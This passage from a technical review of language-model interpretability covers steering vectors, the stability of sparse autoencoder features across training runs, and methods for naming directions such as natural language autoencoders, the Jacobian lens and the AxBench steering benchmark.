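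Another problem with the principal component experiment is that two vectors will also get similar scores if neither steers the model. This could have happened here, because principal components of length 1 seemed to have little effect in Im and Li's comparison. Ruling it out would require comparing each vector's output with unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot scores for coefficients from 0 to 3, but only for v with and without the random additions.

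The sign of the −0.54 cosine is also doubtful, because a principal component's sign is arbitrary until someone checks it. The steering software *EasySteer* (2025) checks the sign automatically, but Venkatesh and Kurapath describe no such check, and without one the cosine could just as well have been +0.54.

The theory also has a gap. J depends on the prompt, so a component has no effect everywhere only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. If a second prompt in the small example has a J with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (3, 4, 0) still changes the logits by 3 and 4, but (3, 4, 12) now changes them by 15 and 4, so one additional prompt is enough to tell the vectors apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that the null spaces have to overlap, but they assume this without measuring it.

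They also estimate the size of the null space indirectly, from how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama they find 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096, depending on the layer. If they took one activation per prompt, as their definitions suggest, this method could not have found more than 199 in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a large effect. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the two kinds of null space to be the same. A real J has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so it may have no null space, whereas a two-by-three table always has one.

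Many vectors probably have nearly the same effect on one particular measure, such as a formality score. Very different emails can get the same formality score because it reduces a whole email to a single number. The experiments therefore do not show that models have a large set of directions with no effect.

### Different vectors, similar pathways

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), a study of refusal, avoids several of these problems. Cheng and colleagues made three refusal vectors for each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: one from a difference of means, one by training on example responses, and one by training on preferences. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. To analyze how the vectors work, they kept only responses in which steering had switched the model between refusing and complying, so two vectors could not appear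 equivalent just because neither changed the model's behavior.

They then looked for each vector's circuit, the set of connections inside the model that carries its effect. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and the circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. When only one vector's circuit was active, the other vectors still had most of their effect, while a random circuit twice the size preserved less than 10% of the effect.

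Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the numbers in these vectors to zero in Gemma, and 96% in Llama, and keep most of the steering effect. The numbers that remained overlapped between methods more than expected by chance. Cosine similarity counts all the numbers, including those with little effect, so it may understate how much two vectors have in common. This supports a modest version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's idea, at least for refusal, which is unusually easy to steer.

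### Sparse autoencoders across seeds and sizes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start training from random weights, so the same question applies to two training runs of the same method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the small model Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Because features have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They paired the features once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

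By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

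The directions an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more in an SAE half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of around 0.3. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked.

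Larger SAEs also merge concepts that smaller ones keep apart. A small SAE might have one feature for "blue" and one for "square", while a large one has a single feature for "blue square", so it needs fewer active features to represent a blue square. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large one, and this second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. They found no size at which an SAE gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

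Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues later reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and a tenth in 5% or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models and dictionary sizes differ and this study matched only decoder vectors.

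Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features harmed the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to surface details, such as a particular string of letters. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

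Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided that region into features differently. This may be because the region, like a plane, has many equally good sets of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

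### What a name could refer to

Researchers could use one name for a family of vectors. "Refusal direction" would then mean any vector that makes a model refuse when added and comply when subtracted, whichever method produced it. To test whether a vector belongs to the family, researchers would need to compare steered with unsteered text on varied prompts. Cheng and colleagues' circuit swap could serve as a stricter test. But a name defined this way would not support the claim that the model represents refusal along one particular vector in the family. Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that effects on the output cannot establish that by themselves, though their experiments do not show how large such families are.

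The other option is to attach the name to an agreed recipe that fixes the model, layer, token position, prompt format, number of examples and formula. Braun and colleagues found cosines above 0.99, which suggests that this can work for a difference of means. But the name can still be inaccurate even if everyone uses the same recipe. For example, the recipe that gave nearly the same vector for six metacognitive traits would presumably do so again in another laboratory.

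For an SAE feature, the recipe would also have to include the random seed, and sharing the trained weights is simpler. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. Its SAEs may therefore be similar partly because they share a starting point.

The family name is enough to describe what a vector does, but anyone who reports a coefficient or a cosine has to give the recipe or the vector itself, because those numbers can differ greatly between two vectors with the same effect.

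## How does a direction get its name?

A researcher can choose a name first and then look for the direction, for example by comparing a model's average activations on formal and informal emails to find "formality". The model may not have a single direction that matches that word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces the directions first, and someone then has to work out what each one stands for. The label they choose may describe the direction badly.

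### Labels from example texts

To label an SAE feature, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, keep the passages in which the feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows labels of this kind, along with the passages, for features of many open models.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) includes a typical example, a feature labelled "act / acting / acted". The passages that activate it most strongly mention Armenia acting after Turkey, creditors who act with impunity, and a gun lobby that no longer acts for gun owners. The label fits all three, but so would "the behaviour of powerful groups". A sentence about a child acting in a school play could test which label is better, because only the first predicts that the feature will be active.

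Automatic scoring works on the same principle. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that goes back to Bills and colleagues (2023). One language model, the explainer, writes a label for a feature from passages in which the tokens that activate it are marked. Another, the judge, is given the label and some new passages. In the detection test, it predicts which of these passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

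A label can fail detection by being too broad or too narrow. For the feature above, the label "verbs" would lead the judge to accept many passages that don't activate the feature, and "lobbyists acting for clients" would lead it to reject many that do.

A label can score well and still be incomplete. The passages that activate a feature most strongly show little about its weaker activity, so the Goodfire neuron that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes would probably get a label that mentions only Colorado. Detection also tests only when a feature is active, so a high-scoring label can still mislead someone who adds the feature's vector to steer a model.

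### Labels from promoted tokens

Another approach uses the model's output vocabulary to label a direction. In its final step, a model computes the logits by multiplying the last activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the same rows by a direction v gives a score u · v for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as the label. If the row for "delighted" were (1, 1, 0) and the row for "gloomy" were (−1, 0, 1), the cheerfulness vector (3, 4, 0) would give "delighted" a score of 7 and "gloomy" a score of −3.

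This method is called the logit lens when it is applied to activations. It ignores any changes made by the layers between the direction and the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) find that it works reasonably well in late layers but gets worse in earlier ones, where the top tokens are often meaningless fragments. A researcher can test such a label by adding the vector and checking whether the listed tokens become more likely.

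### Natural language autoencoders

A list of tokens cannot express much, and passages from a collection still need interpreting. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduce a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. They train two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to reproduce the original activation. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

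If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The squared error is 0.08. If this were the average error, and guessing h̄ gave an average error of 0.4, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

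Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense at this task, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

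The verbalizer and the reconstructor then train together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to good reconstructions. The reconstructor learns to get closer to the original activation from the verbalizer's descriptions. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Training takes a lot of compute. The joint stage for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a collaboration that makes NLAs for open models available on Neuronpedia.

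The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to make sense. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must have been using mostly the ordinary meaning of the text.

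But the verbalizer's claims were often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such errors follow from the training objective, because a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If the verbalizer named the *Sillok* for every text about Korean history, the reconstructor would learn to use the name, and the score would be as good as with a true sentence. The argument is sound, but in practice reconstruction does carry some information about truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted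 single claims, deleting a true one hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to judge any individual claim.

A good reconstruction score therefore cannot show that a name is correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description separately, which is easiest when the activation comes from a known text. More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. Its method, Flow-NLA, limited this increase by rewarding the verbalizer for narrowing the range of activations that fit a description, rather than for matching one activation. In *Evaluating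 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with extensions to the NLA method, which also let an NLA use activations from several layers and positions.

Steering vectors pose a further problem because they are usually differences between activations, and an NLA trains only on whole activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations from four open models, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to the verbalizer. At the most informative token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The expected word usually appeared even when the activation for the third word alone never evoked it. Each combination adds two activations and subtracts one, so it may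 resemble an ordinary activation more than a steering vector does. However, the same NLAs were also given plain differences between the activations of a model and those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, and their descriptions named the word for most of the versions tested.

A steering vector has no source text to compare with its description. One option is to edit the description and test whether the model's output changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to fit, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered with the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for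 it. A failure is hard to interpret, because the description might be right but the reconstruction poor, or the plan might depend mainly on a different layer.

### Texts written to activate a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues replace the description with an example. They train a language model to take a direction v and write a text x that activates it, and they call this model a maximally activating example metamodel, or MAEM. The score for a text is

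s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. Anyone with the original model can check the answer by running the text through it once and computing the cosines. The score needs no judge and no trained reconstructor.

Training again starts with examples that pair each activation with the text that came before it, and each SAE direction with the passages that activate it most. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writer for high scores. All the experiments use layer 42 of one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

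De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this on 512 features from an SAE that had played no part in training. For 89% of the features, at least one of eight generated texts raised the feature's activity above the SAE's threshold. For about 30% of the features, the generated texts activated the feature more strongly than any passage in a collection of 10 million tokens, so searching a collection can miss a feature's strongest examples.

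For 6.5% of the features, all 64 attempts failed. The method failed most often on rare features and those that depend on position. It missed 29% of the features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those for topics. A language model that had seen passages from the collection could write suitable texts, so such texts do exist. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone sometimes contains too little information about the context in which its feature is active.

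They also compared several methods on two sets of steering vectors, one with differences of means for 334 concepts and one with vectors trained on preferences for 119 behaviours. For each vector, a judge model read up to eight texts from each method and picked the vector's concept from ten descriptions, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

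| What the judge read | Differences of means | Preference-trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the MAEM | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Summary of J-lens tokens | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Passages from a collection | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| New texts known to show the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |

These figures probably overstate the share of vectors that each method would name correctly unaided, because choosing from ten descriptions is easier than writing one, especially if the other nine concern unrelated things. Steered output also helps to identify a vector, but for the differences of means, texts that activate the vector revealed its concept more often than texts produced by steering with it. Some vectors may be easier to recognise from what activates them than from their effect on the output.

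A forward pass can show that a text fails to activate a direction, but not that someone has summarized the texts correctly. If every generated text about acting also concerned politics, a wrong summary would go unnoticed. This problem does arise, because MAEM texts vary less than passages from a collection. Given labels based on MAEM texts, the judge accepted only 38% of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for labels based on collected passages. The MAEM labels were too narrow, although they also produced fewer false alarms.

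For SAE features, the target was the encoder vector, but researchers usually steer with the decoder vector. The 89% therefore measures how well the method finds what a feature responds to. Researchers still need to test separately whether a name describes the effect of steering.

### From a word to a direction

Researchers can also start with a list of words and look for a direction for each one. *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this for 1,036 named features, each pairing a concept with its opposite. The vectors come from synthetic stories, so they might capture something about the stories instead of the concept. To test this, the experimenters searched samples of 128,000 real chats and 128,000 web texts for passages whose activations pointed most strongly along each vector, and kept up to 128 candidates.

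Every feature had at least one confirmed example for every model tested, and nearly all had at least 16 in one of the two collections. A name would fail if none of the top candidates showed the concept. This standard is lenient because a name could pass with one good example and many bad ones, but it rules out names that fit only invented stories.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for getting a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary without writing any example texts. It corrects the logit lens by accounting for the intervening layers.

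Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that position and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ, the shift is nearly proportional to it:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, as in the null-space argument, but it ends at the final activation and not at the logits. The J-lens uses its average,

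J = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

which Gurnee and colleagues estimate from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

Now take one token, with its row u of the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the token's logit is u · h_final. Adding δ therefore changes the logit, on average, by

u · (J δ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector v = Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector. Among all vectors δ of a given length, the one that points along v makes v · δ largest. So v is the direction in which a small push raises the token's average logit the most.

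Suppose each activation has three numbers, J has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and u is (1, 2, 0). Then v is (1, 2, 2). The logit lens would use u, which has a zero in the third position, even though the later layers add twice the third number to the first. A push of length 1 along v raises the logit by 3, while an equal push along u raises it by about 2.2.

The averaging matters because a single prompt can give a word an unusual role. If a prompt asks for the opposite of a word, strengthening "hot" may make the model more likely to write "cold". A Jacobian from this prompt alone could give "cold" a vector that points partly toward hot. Most prompts don't ask for opposites, so the effect should largely average out over many prompts, leaving directions that make the model likely to say a word in general. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the logit lens and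 one other method, and more data improved it modestly.

The average also includes later positions, so a word can have a strong J-lens vector at a point where the model is not about to write it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the Soccer vector with an equal component along the Rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

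This alone is weak evidence for the name, because the method selects vectors that make the model say the word. Showing that a vector stands for a concept requires evidence that it also affects answers that don't contain the word. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one country's vector for another's in questions about facts such as the country's capital. In 42 of 48 cases, the model's top answer became the one for the new country. The same kind of swap failed in all 48 cases involving relations between numbers, though a stronger intervention often helped. At least for these tasks, the name "France" may therefore be better justified than the name "seven".

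The J-lens can also label a direction that someone has already found. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses two methods. The first ranks tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with the direction. The second looks for a small set of J-lens vectors whose sum is close to the direction. The second method tends to give a less repetitive list of words, because once "happy" is in the sum, "glad" adds little. If the sum is still far from the direction, the words describe the direction poorly.

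A concept vector often remains far from its closest approximation in J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for many concepts from the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and approximated each with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation covered only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, but that small part had most of the influence on what the model said. When they repeated the swap experiment with both parts scaled to the same size, the part that J-lens vectors could express brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. So the words may describe what a vector makes a model say but leave most of the vector unnamed.

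The terms vary between papers. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for all the points that can be reached by adding a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive coefficients. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) studies whether a rotation can carry these vectors from one model to another, and uses "J-space" for the arrangement of the token vectors themselves. It also sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, as does Gurnee and colleagues' own pseudocode. Summing changes the length of the vectors, and therefore which coefficients suit them.

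### Concepts longer than one token

The main limit of the J-lens is that every name has to be a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, appears as two separate entries, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. "Blackmail" appears as "black". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if only "photo" appears, it could refer to photoperiodism or several other words. Even a complete list of words leaves out how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one fact or to three unrelated thoughts. The readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

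Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For the template lens, Claude writes short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words and stop just before the word. The vector for word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation at the end of the passages for w, and μ is the average over all the words. This is a difference of means with a correction. The matrix Σ records how activations usually vary, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the parts of the difference that lie along common variations. The term λI, a small number λ times the identity matrix, keeps the inverse stable.

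The template lens can read "blackmail" as one word. It also passed a test in which the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. The model answered "Russian", then "German" after Tchaikovsky's template was swapped for Beethoven's. The J-lens could not pass this test because vectors for fragments such as "tch" and "beeth" do not stand for composers. However, some words rank high in many texts where they seem irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues remove these words from the list, which helps but gives no reason to trust the words that remain.

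The oracle lens uses a trained model to propose whole phrases. A second trained model turns these into template-like vectors, and the phrases score well if a sum of their vectors comes close to the activation. For a passage of faulty code, the lens produced a phrase about deleting keys while looping over them, which was the bug. On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance, after a correction like the one in the template formula. Gurnee and colleagues expect fewer invented details than from an NLA, because the second model stays fixed while the first learns to write phrases.

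### Teaching a model a new word

Some concepts may have no good word in any vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) invent words for such concepts in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add a row for each new word to the model's table of token vectors and keep every other number in the model fixed. The training prompts contain an ordinary question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", and the responses show the concept, for instance by being one sentence long. Gradient descent adjusts the word's row until the word makes the model respond that way.

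This method adds an input word rather than a vector inside the network. The word takes effect when it appears in a prompt, and it passes through all the layers like any other word. The method does not identify a direction in a middle layer or provide a coefficient for turning the concept up or down.

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4B-IT seven such words, one at a time, with 2,100 training examples each. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training responses. The word for one-sentence answers closed 98%, and the word for long answers closed only 36%.

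They then asked the model what the new words meant, and it could often give a usable definition although it had never seen one. To check a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the behaviour again, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. One word, which made the model use "like" very often, closed the whole gap, but its description clearly failed, closing only 32%.

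When Gemma was asked for synonyms of the invented word for one-sentence answers, some of its suggestions looked wrong but worked. One was "lack". When the experimenters requested "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the invented word. Its median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because people see no connection between them, but they have a similar effect on models. The experiment was informal, and the experimenters themselves judged that people would miss the connection. Someone might well guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out.

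A description can also score well in plug-in evaluation without capturing what the invented word means. For the word that produced incorrect answers, Gemma described responses with missing words, cut-off sentences or random characters. The longer description scored 127%, so it produced wrong answers to an even greater degree than the training examples showed. But a request for broken text would lead to wrong answers whether or not the invented word meant broken text. To detect this error, experimenters would have to compare the responses themselves, for example by checking whether the invented word produces fluent but false answers while its description produces fragments.

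## Does the name predict what the direction does?

Most labels for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features describe the texts that activate the features. Researchers who steer with a feature expect the model to write about whatever its label describes, but the texts that activate a feature can differ from what the model writes when steered with it.

### AxBench

A dispute about this began in January 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues that tests both detection and steering. They took lists of 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it. Most of the other methods need training examples, so for each concept GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones.

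In the detection test, a method has to pick out the texts that contain the concept. Some of the other texts use a related word in a different sense to make the test harder. The score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model follows everyday instructions while the experimenter pushes it toward the concept. A judge model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

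score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In a later experiment with the same scoring, Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

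Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, used five instructions to choose the best one, and scored it on five others. The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1 is the benchmark's own method, which trains one vector to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
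|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features did badly on both tests. People usually cite that result, but the last two rows matter more for naming. To give SAEs the same advantage as the other methods, Wu and colleagues also used the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved greatly, but steering got slightly worse. The classifier was among the best detectors but steered worse than any SAE feature. Detection was a fairly easy test, since a method that just counts words scored 0.914, but a good score on it did not guarantee any effect on the output.

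AxBench tests a vector and its name together. If a feature labelled "Paris" reliably made the model write about trains, the judge would give it 0 for the concept, as if the vector had done nothing. A low score can therefore come from a weak vector or a wrong label. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain part of their result, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

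*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines features whose activity is strongly associated with a model's answer on a task, and compares that association with the effect of a small steering push. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and it had the opposite sign for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs, depending on the setup. An attribution score, which takes little compute and estimates how much a feature contributes to the answer, predicted the effect much better. Its sign matched the steering effect in at least 379 of 380 pairs, even for larger pushes.

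### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens links to the feature's decoder vector.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest as the next word. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

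P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

Vocabularies are so large that r/|V| is close to zero for any highly ranked token. If "hair" was very unlikely before steering, and steering makes it the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It is active on the word "primary", and its top five logit-lens tokens are all forms of that word. When Arad and colleagues steered with it on the prompt "She saw a", moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

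The names of features that score high on both can mislead more subtly. One such feature has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it filled the text with "lenses". The label is correct for the word the feature detects, but steering promotes a word that often follows it.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. A label based on activating texts may therefore describe an early feature well but be nearly useless for predicting what steering with that feature will do.

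They then ran AxBench's steering test on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares the results with those Wu and colleagues had reported for the same layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
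| SAE features, unfiltered, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, unfiltered, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the scores in the last row. Their own unfiltered scores were higher than those, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. Filtering raised these unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes every concept whose feature has a low output score, whereas the other methods were scored on the full list. The result shows that a quick test can find features worth steering with, but many concepts on the list may have no such feature.

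### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAEs and replaced the labels, in work from May 2026. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If this share is above a threshold, they count the feature as predicting the tag. They then score each pair of feature and tag with

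F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of posts it picks out that lack the tag. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours high thresholds, which pick out posts mainly about baseball rather than posts that just mention it. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of tag and feature.

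The steering tests used two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 20 instructions for each pair. With tags from several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where it scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model. Prompting still scored higher overall. On the judge's concept rating alone, steering with the new labels came close to prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia labels scored far lower. Only this rating depends on the label, so the result is good evidence that the new labels describe the features' effects more accurately.

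Omitting the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This is surprising, because without that score the method chooses labels purely by what activates a feature, as AxBench did when it chose features by detection. The result was probably better than AxBench's partly because Jørgensen and Hansen did not need a feature for every concept. They could search thousands of features and many tags and keep only the closest matches, whereas AxBench had to use the best detector it could find for each of 500 concepts, however poor the match. Better labels also weren't the whole explanation, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels.

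The judge may have underrated some of the steering. When asked for the history of Walt Disney, a model steered with an ornithology feature described a plain little bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave the response 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 to a response steered with a "Spain" feature, which contained code with a comment in Spanish. That feature's label is arguably close but not quite right. A more serious limitation is that the method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another public set of SAEs, so its success may depend on the model or the SAEs.

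### Turning up "AI self-disclaimer"

AxBench reports how well a feature works at its best steering strength, so a label could be accurate at that strength and wrong at others. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tests features across a wide range of strengths, alone and in combination, and compares them with random vectors.

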